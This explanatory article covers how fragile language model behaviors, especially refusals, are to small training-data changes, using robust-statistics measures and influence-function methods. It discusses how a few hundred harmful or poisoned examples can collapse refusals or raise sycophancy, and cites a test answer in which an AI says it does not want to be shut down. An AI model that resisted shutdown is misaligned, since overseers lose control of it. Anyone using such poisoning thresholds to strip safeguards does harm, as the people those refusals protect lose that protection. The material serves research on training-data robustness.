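# Which language model behaviors are most fragile to small changes in training data

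## What fragility to training data means, in the terms of robust statistics

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network's predictions fit a very large body of text, and whatever the model later does, from answering in French to declining a dangerous request, results from that process. A behavior is fragile to training data if a small change in the data changes the behavior a good deal. Some behaviors shift after a few hundred new examples, while others remain stable after far more.

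Developers routinely train finished models further for their own purposes, so it matters in practice which behaviors are fragile. Statisticians have studied an older version of this problem since the 1960s: how far a few bad measurements can throw off an average or a regression line. Their field, robust statistics, has two measures of fragility that carry over to language models fairly well. Which of two behaviors is more fragile can depend on the measure used.

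### How a language model gets its behavior

Training runs in stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole process for six open models. The largest learned to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of better-selected material, a phase called mid-training. The result is a base model, which already has most of its knowledge but, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), generally does not yet suit practical applications. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions.

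Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small data set, turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations, typically a request paired with a good answer, and learns to produce similar answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, labeled to show which is better, and makes that answer more likely. Many developers also use reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The order of these stages varies. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning on its largest model before a final round of supervised fine-tuning, and gave two of its small models a brief preference stage at the end because long training had left them prone to repetitive loops.

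These later stages use far less data. For Olmo 3, a family of open models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training. Post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining, though it shapes much of what people notice about an assistant, such as its manner and its refusals.

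Researchers measure a behavior by giving the model a set of test prompts and calculating the share that produce the behavior, called the behavior rate. For example, a model that refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests has a refusal rate of 95%. A behavior rate depends on the training data much as an average income depends on a list of incomes, but through a far longer calculation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) writes this dependence as m(θ*(D)), where θ*(D) is the weights produced by training on a data set D, and m is a measurement that turns those weights into a number. A statistic is a number computed from data, so a behavior rate is a statistic, and we can ask the same questions about it that statisticians ask about an average.

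### The influence curve and the breakdown point

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, put the usual share of wrong values in a real data set at 5 to 10%. These errors range from misplaced decimal points to measurements of the wrong thing. How much harm they do depends on the estimate.

The numbers 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11 have a mean of 5 and a median, or middle value, of 4. If someone mistypes the 11 as 1,011, the mean jumps to 205 but the median stays at 4. A bigger typing error would move the mean further, without limit. One bad value can raise the median to 6 at most, and two can raise it to 11 at most, which is still one of the original numbers. It takes three bad values out of five to move the median without limit.

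Hampel's influence curve describes what a very small amount of bad data does. Let F be the distribution of the data and T the estimate. Shift a small share ε of the weight to a single point x, and divide the resulting movement of the estimate by ε:

IC(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Here δₓ stands for a distribution with all its weight at x. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats the influence curve as essentially the first derivative of the estimate. For the mean, the curve is x minus the mean, a straight line that rises without limit. Adding a sixth number x to the five above moves their mean by (x − 5)/6, which is the influence at x times the new point's share of the data. For the median, the curve levels off. Adding either 20 or 20 million as the sixth number moves the median from 4 to 5.

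The gross-error sensitivity is the greatest height of the curve, ignoring sign. It measures the most that a tiny amount of bad data, placed at the worst possible point, can shift the estimate per unit of weight. It is infinite for the mean but finite for the median of an ordinary smooth distribution.

The breakdown point measures how much bad data an estimate can tolerate. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the finite-sample version in 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines it as the smallest fraction k/n such that altering k of the n data points can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For five numbers, this is 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives the general formulas as 1/n for the mean and ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. As the sample grows, the mean's breakdown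 point approaches zero and the median's approaches one half. If shifting every data point by the same amount also shifts an estimate of the center by that amount, its breakdown point cannot exceed about one half, because beyond that the bad data can't be distinguished from the good.

The difference also appears in real data. Hampel reanalyzed ten measurements of extra sleep under two drugs, which textbooks had copied for decades as an example of well-behaved data. The mean was 1.58 and the median 1.30. Leaving out one suspicious value, 4.6, lowered the mean to 1.24 but left the median unchanged.

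The breakdown point complements the influence curve, which is a straight-line approximation and so is accurate only within some distance of the original data. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalled introducing the breakdown point in a 1968 thesis to indicate how large that distance might be. The accompanying rule of thumb is that, under mild conditions, the approximation is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. This rule comes from experience with simple estimates, such as the center of a distribution, and is not guaranteed to hold for a neural network.

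### Carrying the measures over to a model

For a language model, the data point is a training example and the estimate is the rate of a behavior, such as how often the model refuses requests. An example's influence is how fast that rate changes as the example gains weight in training. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest such influence, in either direction, across all possible examples. Nobody can test every possible text, so any measured value is a lower bound on the true one. Influence functions, which estimate these effects without retraining the network, come directly from Hampel's influence curve.

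The breakdown point has to be adapted before it can be applied to behavior rates. A behavior rate lies between 0 and 1, so bad data cannot move it arbitrarily far, and under a literal reading of Donoho and Huber's definition it never breaks down. Davies and Gather discuss the same problem with proportions and doubt that comparing breakdown points is useful except where shifting or rescaling the data shifts or rescales the estimate to match. This is a serious objection, and it applies to behavior rates. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) interprets the definition less strictly, recommending that we keep to its spirit, in which breakdown means that a result has become useless. It suggests that a classifier breaks down once it does no better than a random guess.

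*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines a breakdown point as the share of the data that must change to move a statistic by a set amount η, rather than to infinity. It pairs this with the m-sensitivity, the largest movement that changing m data points can cause. For the five numbers, the m-sensitivity of the median is 2 with one changed value, 7 with two, and unlimited with three. With η at 5, the median needs two changed values where the mean needs one. With η at 2, one changed value is enough for both, so the median's advantage disappears. For a language model, the natural η is the distance from the current behavior rate to a level the developer would regard as failure. The breakdown point is then the smallest amount of changed data that pushes the rate past that level.

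### What counts as a small change

A figure such as "250 examples" means little until several choices are specified, including whether data is added, removed or replaced. Replacing three of the five numbers ruins their median. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) instead counts bad numbers added to the good ones, and by that definition it takes five. Removal cannot ruin either estimate in this sense, because the remaining numbers still lie between 1 and 11. Fine-tuning adds data, filtering removes it, and swapping labels replaces it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's influence by removal, so their results need not predict the effect of additions. A behavior learned from thousands of near-identical examples may hardly change when a few hundred of them are removed, but may still be lost when a few hundred examples of the opposite behavior are added.

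The size of a change depends greatly on whether it is measured as a count or as a share of the data. Suppose the 250 examples have 400 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in all. They would make up a quarter of a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and 150,000 pairs in its preference stage. For that model, 250 pairs would be one in 600 of the preference data, and 100,000 tokens would be about one part in 70 million of the pretraining data. An example's influence also varies by stage. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 5,000 times smaller in that model's preference stage than at its pretraining peak. Poisoning studies have directly tested whether the count or the share better predicts damage.

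The effect of a change in training data also depends on whether the change is random or chosen by an adversary to do the most harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on random changes to a public set of human preferences used to train reward models, which score answers in place of a human judge. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" were swapped at random in 0 to 50% of the pairs. With 10% swapped, the models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, the smaller of the two models was still right more than 61% of the time. Its accuracy fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels no longer hold any information. But the gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer shrank steadily as more labels were swapped, so the same corruption can look nearly harmless or gradually damaging depending on the measure.

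The breakdown point measures the worst case, so random damage to the data is a poor guide to it. Theory is further along for random damage, which is milder. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) proves guarantees for preference training under Huber's contamination model, in which each data point has a small fixed chance of coming from an arbitrary bad source. Proving comparable guarantees against an adversary who adapts to the data remains an open problem in the general case.

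For the same reason, experiments on language models can establish an upper bound on a behavior's breakdown point more easily than a lower bound. If 250 examples break a behavior, its breakdown point is at most 250 under those conditions, but if they fail to break it, a different set of 250 still might.

### When slope and threshold disagree

Two hypothetical behaviors show how the measures can give different results. Both start at a rate of 95% and count as failed at 50%. Behavior A loses one percentage point for every 10 harmful examples. Behavior B stays at 95% through 200 harmful examples, then falls to 5% by 250.

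| Harmful examples | Rate of behavior A | Rate of behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 85% | 95% |
| 200 | 75% | 95% |
| 250 | 70% | 5% |
| 450 | 50% | 5% |

A is more fragile than B when measured by slope, but less fragile when measured by breakdown point. At 100 examples, A has lost 10 points and B has lost none, but B fails somewhere between 200 and 250 examples, while A doesn't fail until 450. A test that stopped at 100 examples would therefore rank A as more fragile.

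The order also depends on the threshold. If failure means dropping below 90%, A fails first, after about 50 examples. A also fails first at any threshold down to 75%, but B fails first at 70% and below. A developer who cannot tolerate a small loss of refusals and one who worries only about total collapse could reasonably protect different behaviors based on the same two curves.

Any method that works from slopes has trouble with B, because B's influence is zero at the start and a straight line drawn from there predicts that it will never fail. Hampel's rule of thumb does not help. At a quarter of B's breakdown point, roughly 55 examples, the line is still exactly right and does not show that B will later fail. The only remedy is to train on larger amounts and plot the whole dose-response curve, which shows the behavior rate against the amount of targeted data.

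Curves like B's may well exist. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on number sequences generated by another copy that habitually agreed with users' mistakes. They defined a breaking point much as above, as the fewest examples at which the rate of such agreement exceeded the original model's by 5%. They found it at about 250 examples, where the rate was near 94%, and they call this a sharp transition. But they tested no sizes between 100 and 250 examples, so the rate could have jumped suddenly or climbed fairly evenly over that range.

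### Where the analogy is loose

Unlike the mean of five numbers, a trained network is not uniquely determined by its data. The classical derivation of influence functions assumes that the training error has one lowest point and that training finds it, and both assumptions are false for large networks. According to work summarized in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), influence functions therefore do not in general predict what would happen if someone left an example out and retrained the network, although they may track a related quantity that is still meaningful.

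Training also starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so the same data set can produce different models. The mean of five numbers doesn't depend on their order, but *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the training data is enough to change the influence scores that several standard methods assign. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that one should ask how data change the whole distribution of possible models. In their small regression problem, the example with the largest effect on the average prediction was not the one with the largest effect on the spread of predictions. Removing a different example barely changed the average but made the outcome of training far less certain.

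A breakdown point is hard to estimate when training runs at the same dose give different results. Suppose that ten training runs of behavior B each use 225 examples, and the behavior's rate falls to 5% in five runs and stays at 95% in the other five. The average is 50%, a rate that none of the ten models shows. With a single run per dose, which is often all that a budget allows, luck would determine which side of 225 the estimated threshold fell on. Reporting how many runs failed at each dose is better than giving one number.

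Because rates are bounded at 0 and 1, comparisons between behaviors need the starting rates as well as the changes. A five-point fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of failures, while a five-point fall from 55% to 50% raises it by a ninth. Two behaviors with identical slopes will also have different breakdown points if one starts closer to the threshold.

Counting answers is also imprecise. With 200 test prompts and a true rate of 95%, chance alone can shift the measured rate by about three points in either direction. One training example shifts the rate of behavior A by a tenth of a point, which is too small to detect by retraining the model and counting refusals again, so researchers have to calculate the effect of single examples.

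## Estimating each training example's effect with influence functions

Influence functions estimate one training example's effect on a model without retraining it. They rely on training having left the model's parameters at or near a minimum of the training error. Counting one example slightly more moves that minimum, and calculus gives the direction and rate of the move. In a simple case, such as averaging a few numbers, the estimate becomes exact as the extra weight on the example approaches zero, but for a language model it depends on several approximations. So far it has worked better for ranking examples than for predicting how much a behavior will change.

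### Deriving the formula

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method from statistics into modern machine learning. The derivation starts with the loss L(z, θ), which measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts the training example z. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text. The goal of training is to find the weights θ̂ that minimize J(θ), the average loss over the n training examples.

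Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The new best weights, θ̂(ε), minimize

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/n amounts to adding another copy of z, and setting it to −1/n amounts to deleting z. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇J(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

where ∇, the gradient, is the list of slopes, one for each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

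H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Solving for the movement of the weights gives dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). If m(θ) is a measurement of some behavior, the chain rule then gives the influence of z on m:

dm/dε = −∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The raised T means that the two lists on either side of it are multiplied entry by entry and summed.

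The gradient of the loss on z tends to be large when the model fits z poorly, so surprising examples tend to have more influence. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian term as the resistance of the other training data to changes in the weights. The weights move less in directions where the loss curves sharply and more where it is nearly flat. The gradient of m measures how sensitive the behavior is to each weight. An example can shift the weights a lot without influencing refusals if refusals don't depend on the weights that moved.

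Estimating a mean is a simple check of the formula. With the squared loss L = ½(z − θ)², the θ that minimizes the average loss is the mean of the data. The gradient of the loss there is the mean minus z, and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore gives z minus the mean, which is Hampel's influence curve for the mean.

The same case shows how the formula errs when the weight is not tiny. For the numbers 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11, it predicts that deleting the 11 will lower the mean of 5 by (11 − 5)/5, or 1.2, but the true fall is 1.5. For deleting both the 6 and the 11, it predicts a fall of 1.4, but the true fall is 2.33. The formula underestimates the fall because it uses the curvature of the full data set, and deleting numbers reduces that curvature. A Newton step instead recomputes the curvature without the deleted data, which gives the right answer for squared loss.

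*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) finds that influence functions make the same kind of error in larger problems, generally capturing the direction of a deletion's effect but often underestimating its size. The paper analyzes logistic regression, a simple classifier, with n examples, d weights and k examples deleted at random. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step grows as √(kd)(k + d)/n², while the Newton step's own error grows only as kd/n². The deletion moves the weights by roughly √(kd)/n, so the influence function's error as a share of the true effect is about (k + d)/n. These results assume that k and d are both far below √n. A language model has billions of weights, so the theorem does not cover it, and the trend is a reason for caution but does not provide a usable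 error bar.

### Giving a behavior a slope

The formula requires a measurement that changes smoothly with the weights. A behavior rate changes in jumps because it is based on a whole-number count, such as the number of refusals. A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the number of refusals, but occasionally it flips an answer.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preferred the grammatically correct sentence in pairs that differ by a word or so, such as one with "noticed themselves" and one with "noticed herself". Accuracy on such pairs also has no useful gradient, so they used the margin, the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the wrong one. They then converted the margin into a smooth penalty, −log σ(margin), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For refusals, a similar margin could compare the log-probability of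 a refusal with that of a compliant answer.

This choice affects which examples look influential. The slope of the penalty is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and 0.007 when it is 5. Pairs the model confidently gets right therefore have little effect on the scores, which mostly reflect what would change the results on uncertain pairs.

### What changes for a large network

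A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang approximated the inverse without building the full matrix, by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a list of numbers. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one gradient. Researchers first combine the gradient of m with the inverse Hessian, once per behavior, and then need only one quick multiplication for each training example's gradient.

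Even so, the repeated multiplications can take thousands of steps. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced them with an approximation called EK-FAC, which let them study models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC treats each layer as independent of the others. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are independent of the gradients at the output, so two small tables can represent the layer's curvature. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have about a trillion entries, while the two small ones have about a million each. EK-FAC then refits the amount of curvature along each direction that the small tables define. Without this correction, the method is called K-FAC.

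TrackStar and GradSim require less compute. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how compressed gradients vary together across examples. GradSim ignores curvature and scores a training example by how similar its gradient is to the gradient of the behavior.

A harder problem is that the derivation assumes the network sits at a single lowest point of the loss, which large networks rarely do. When the assumption fails, the Hessian can have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which makes its inverse undefined or misleading. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, a λ of 0.01 reduces the factor multiplying an example's effect from 10,000 to about 99.

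These repairs change the quantity that the formula estimates. Grosse and colleagues, following earlier work by Juhan Bae and others, describe it as the response of the weights that minimize

(1/n) Σ D(θ, θ̂; xᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here θ̂ is the weights that training produced, whether or not they are a minimum. D measures how far the outputs for training input xᵢ have moved from those of the trained model, and the last term penalizes distance between the new weights and the old. The estimate therefore describes a finished model that shifts slightly to fit z better while changing as little else as possible, rather than a model trained from scratch without z.

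Influence functions start from a finished model, which may be an advantage for questions about fine-tuning, because fine-tuning does too. But real fine-tuning has no penalty that holds all the other outputs in place, and it can change the weights much more. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of a new internal circuit.

### From small classifiers to language models

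Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they deleted each of the 500 most influential images in turn, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the real ones. They repeated the test with the 100 most influential images on a neural network that had only 2,616 weights and had not finished converging. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

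In one of their demonstrations, a model's behavior toward an entire group depended on four training records. They trained the model to predict hospital readmission from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, after removing all but four of the children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, the four training children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

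Grosse and colleagues found that the total influence on a typical behavior of a pretrained language model was spread over many training sequences, although a few had far more influence than most. This suggests that deleting a few documents would seldom remove such a behavior, but it does not rule out that a few hundred new examples could override it.

Model size also changed which texts were most influential. One test used an answer in which an AI assistant says it does not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 training sequences shared words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential sequences included a science fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man struggling to survive in the desert. If this pattern holds, keyword search is a poor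 way to find the data that supports a large model's behavior. The evidence is limited because Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining data, used only some of the network's layers, and did not cover fine-tuning. They also checked their estimates against the local response described above, not against retraining.

### Predicting the spread over training runs

To account for the randomness of training, Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's influence as a difference between two distributions of outcomes:

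DistInf(z) = Δ(distribution of m with z in the data, distribution of m without z)

Each distribution covers many training runs, and Δ is any measure of how much two distributions differ. If Δ is the difference in means, it gives ordinary influence averaged over runs. If Δ is the change in variance, it identifies examples that make the outcome more or less predictable. Δ can also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other.

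A training example's average effect is not enough to decide whether to delete it. *f-INE* illustrates this with two data points that have the same average effect on accuracy. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one training run out of ten. A developer who trains once would do better to delete the first, while a developer who trains many times and keeps the best model would prefer to delete the second.

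Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate the distribution without retraining on the changed data. They train several models on the full data and calculate each model's response r, the rate at which its final weights change as z is given less weight in training. They then shift each model's weights by r/N, where N is the number of training examples, and compare the outcomes before and after the shift. The most faithful way to calculate r is to differentiate through every step of training, which takes a lot of computation. They prove that this response approaches the influence function, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat, when training runs long enough with shrinking steps and ends in a local minimum. The proof does not require the loss to have a single lowest point. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between this response and the influence function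 rose to about 90% late in training.

This also suggests that influence functions may be more accurate than they appear in tests where they fail to predict the effect of deleting one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the results of such tests are mostly noise. Suppose that a deletion moves a refusal rate by 0.1 points, and that repeated runs on the same data differ with a standard deviation of 1 point. Reducing the standard error of the comparison to 0.05 points would take 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. A low correlation between predicted and measured effects over a few runs would therefore be weak evidence against the estimate.

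Influence functions work poorly for a behavior that collapses in some training runs and survives in others. They estimate the effect of an extra example as a small linear change to the trained model's parameters, so a run that ended at a 95% refusal rate will still be near 95% after the change. They can't predict that the extra example would have made refusals collapse in that run.

### Reading influence from a covariance

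Another approach avoids the Hessian. Imagine shaking the trained weights at random, but only as far as they continue to fit the training data, while recording the loss on example z and the measurement m. If m tends to fall whenever the loss on z rises, then training harder on z, which lowers its loss, should raise m. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, express this as

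BIF(z, m) = −Cov(L(z, θ), m(θ))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The weights θ are random draws with probability proportional to

exp(−Σ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²)

The sum favors weights that fit the training data. The other term keeps the weights close to the trained weights θ̂, and a larger γ keeps them closer.

We can check the formula on the earlier example, the mean of five numbers. With squared loss and γ at 0, the draws are normally distributed with mean 5 and variance 1/5. The formula then gives (z − 5)/5, which is the influence curve, z − 5, multiplied by one data point's share of the data, 1/5. Kreer and colleagues show that for well-behaved models the leading term of their formula is the classical influence function. The remaining terms reflect features of the loss that the Hessian leaves out.

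A covariance can also describe the effect of a whole category of data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, mix a new source of text into the training distribution:

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

Here q is the original distribution, q′ is the new source, such as computer code or legal text, and h is its share. This is Hampel's contaminated distribution with an entire source in place of a single point. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of m responds:

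χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨m⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(m, ΔL)

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ mean an average over the random draws of weights, n is the number of training samples, and β controls how strongly the draws favor low loss. ΔL is the average loss on the new source minus the average loss on the original data. Since developers mostly choose among sources, a susceptibility may be more useful to them than a single document's score.

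Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to study a model's internal parts rather than its visible behavior. The quantity they measured, m, tracked the loss while only one attention head varied. Attention heads are components that carry information between positions in a text. In a model with 3 million weights and 16 heads, the responses separated heads with different functions, including those that continue repeated sequences. A model this small has no refusals to measure, so applying the method to refusals would be a considerable extrapolation.

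The main weakness of both methods is the sampling. Kreer and colleagues report that the results depend on settings such as γ and β, which nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose, and that sampling is harder for language models than for image models.

### Tests against retraining

The most common test of influence scores retrains a model on many random subsets of its data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) retrains GPT-2 on 100 subsets, each containing half of a collection of Wikipedia text. The influence scores are used to predict the loss on new text for each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual losses. Because only the order counts, a method that underestimated every effect by a factor of ten could still get a perfect score. The paper also deletes the most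 influential blocks of text and retrains with five random seeds to test whether the deletions have a real effect.

Kreer and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score to compare their covariance method with EK-FAC. The two scored about equally well on a set of small photographs, but EK-FAC did better on fine-tuning a language model with 14 million weights. The covariance method's main advantage was its speed on the largest language models in the comparison, where it was about 100 times faster. On the small image models, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

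In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behavior.

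A high score could also come from an incidental resemblance between a training text and the test prompt. To check for this, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on all the training text and another on only the sentences without a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the property, the researchers knew the removed sentences were responsible and could see whether influence functions ranked them highly.

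The experiments covered four grammatical constructions and a set of facts about the world, using GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The methods ranked training sentences by comparing their influence on a correct test sentence with their influence on an incorrect version. Sentences with the tested property scored higher on average than the rest in most combinations of property, method and training size, but the ten highest-ranked sentences were less consistent. For "there are few cars" constructions, up to 86% of the top ten had the property. The share was at most 51% for certain question forms and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% with one text collection and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the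 weakest. An ordinary keyword search found relevant sentences for reflexive pronouns every time.

Many of the apparent misses were related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia contained sentences that mentioned only one of a fact's two entities, such as Paris without France, more often (66%) than sentences that mentioned both (19%).

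Filtering harmed the learning of negation words much more than the learning of facts. In the largest model, removing the relevant sentences cut accuracy on negation words from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the sentences that supported facts lowered the share of facts the model knew by less than 4 percentage points, from about 20%. Imperfect filters or lucky guesses based on related text may partly explain this small drop, so it is unclear whether factual knowledge is itself robust.

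Dai and colleagues tested whether the indirect evidence matters. They set aside sentences that directly showed a grammatical construction, then deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training text. After retraining, accuracy on the construction fell more than it did after deleting similar sentences at random, for all 15 constructions and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the sentences selected for a different construction lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the effect was largely specific to the construction.

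This is the strongest evidence here that influence scores identify data with real effects, though the models had only 67 million weights. It also suggests that constructions the models had never learned well are the most fragile to deletion, since the largest losses generally occurred there.

### Stability across random seeds

Even a tiny change in the order of the training data can alter influence scores. When *f-INE* swapped the positions of two images of the same handwritten digit, one of them scored high when it came early and much lower when it came later. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one seed at each size, so some of the differences they found between constructions could be due to chance.

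*f-INE* treats influence as a statistical test. It repeatedly measures how closely the gradient of a training batch matches the gradient of a test question, with and without a given training example in the batch. The example's score, μ, is the distance between two standard bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as the two sets of measurements. An example whose effect is small compared with the usual variation gets a score near zero.

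The largest test used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on instruction data that included 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden or 50 about abortion, and repeated the training with three seeds. They compared their scores with those from LESS, a method that averages gradient similarity over the course of training. Relative to their average size, the new scores varied 64% less between seeds than the LESS scores did, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of variability. The top fifth of the new ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted examples about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking.

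### Ranking examples, and the problem of thresholds

These results support using influence functions to rank training examples by their effect on one behavior, especially when the scores are averaged over many examples or several seeds. Comparing different behaviors is harder. Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to the same length before comparing them, and Dai and colleagues divide by a measure of each training gradient's size. Both methods keep a few unusual texts from dominating the rankings but discard information about how far a behavior would move. A top score of 0.8 for grammar and 0.4 for facts would therefore not mean that grammar is twice as fragile. A fair comparison needs unscaled scores, with both behaviors measured in the same units.

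Even an exact influence score gives only the rate of change at the model's current weights. Suppose the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying) start at 6 for every harmful prompt, and each harmful training example lowers them by 0.03.

| Harmful examples | Log-odds of refusal | Refusal rate | Rate predicted from the initial slope |
|---|---|---|---|
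| 0 | 6 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3 | 95.3% | 99.0% |
| 200 | 0 | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| 300 | −3 | 4.7% | 97.5% |

Each example shifts the model by the same amount, but the refusal rate barely changes at first and then falls sharply. An influence function for the refusal rate would predict a drop of 1.5 points after 200 examples, while the actual drop is almost 50 points.

Measuring the log-odds instead would give the right answer here. Dividing the starting value of 6 by the slope of 0.03 puts the halfway point at 200 examples. This works only because the slope in the table is constant. In real training, each example changes the model, so the effect of later examples may grow or shrink. Researchers who add up influence scores to find a set of examples that would flip a result make the same assumption, and have to retrain the model to check it.

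## Finding the smallest data change that flips a result

Researchers can roughly estimate a breakdown point by adding up influence scores, starting with the most influential examples, until the total is large enough to reverse the result. If retraining without those examples does reverse it, the result is at least that fragile. If not, a better-chosen set may still reverse it. Proving that no small set can do so requires a certificate, a different kind of method that gives a lower bound on the breakdown point. So far, searches have worked mainly on regressions and simple classifiers, and the main certificates apply to groups of models that vote, not to a single ordinary model.

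### Counting the removals that reverse a conclusion

Economists often draw a conclusion from the sign of one estimate, such as the effect of a loan program on profits. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how few data points an analyst would have to drop to change such a conclusion. Checking every possible set of points is impractical even for small studies. A sample of 400 has over a billion subsets of four, so repeating a one-second analysis with each subset removed would take more than 33 years.

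Their shortcut chooses which points to remove using only the original analysis. It uses influence scores to estimate how much the result would change without each data point, then drops points, starting with those that contribute most to the result, until the predicted total change is enough to flip it. Suppose the result is 2.0 and the three largest contributions to it are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Dropping these points in turn gives predicted results of 1.1, 0.4 and −0.2, so removing all three should make the result negative. The analyst then reruns the analysis without them. If the sign changes, the result is fragile, however inaccurate the scores were.

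One of their cases is a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was a loss of $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping one household turned this into a gain of $0.40, almost exactly as the scores predicted. Dropping 15 households, or 0.09% of the sample, produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03. This significant gain is harder to dismiss than the change of sign alone, which is not very surprising because the original estimate was already indistinguishable from zero.

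A study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, is a stronger example because its original results were statistically significant. For most of its seven health outcomes, dropping around 0.5% of the roughly 22,000 people reversed the sign of the effect. The most robust outcome required dropping a little over 1%. For one outcome, dropping 10 people made the effect no longer significant. Other results that Broderick and colleagues examined held even after removing 5% or 10% of the data.

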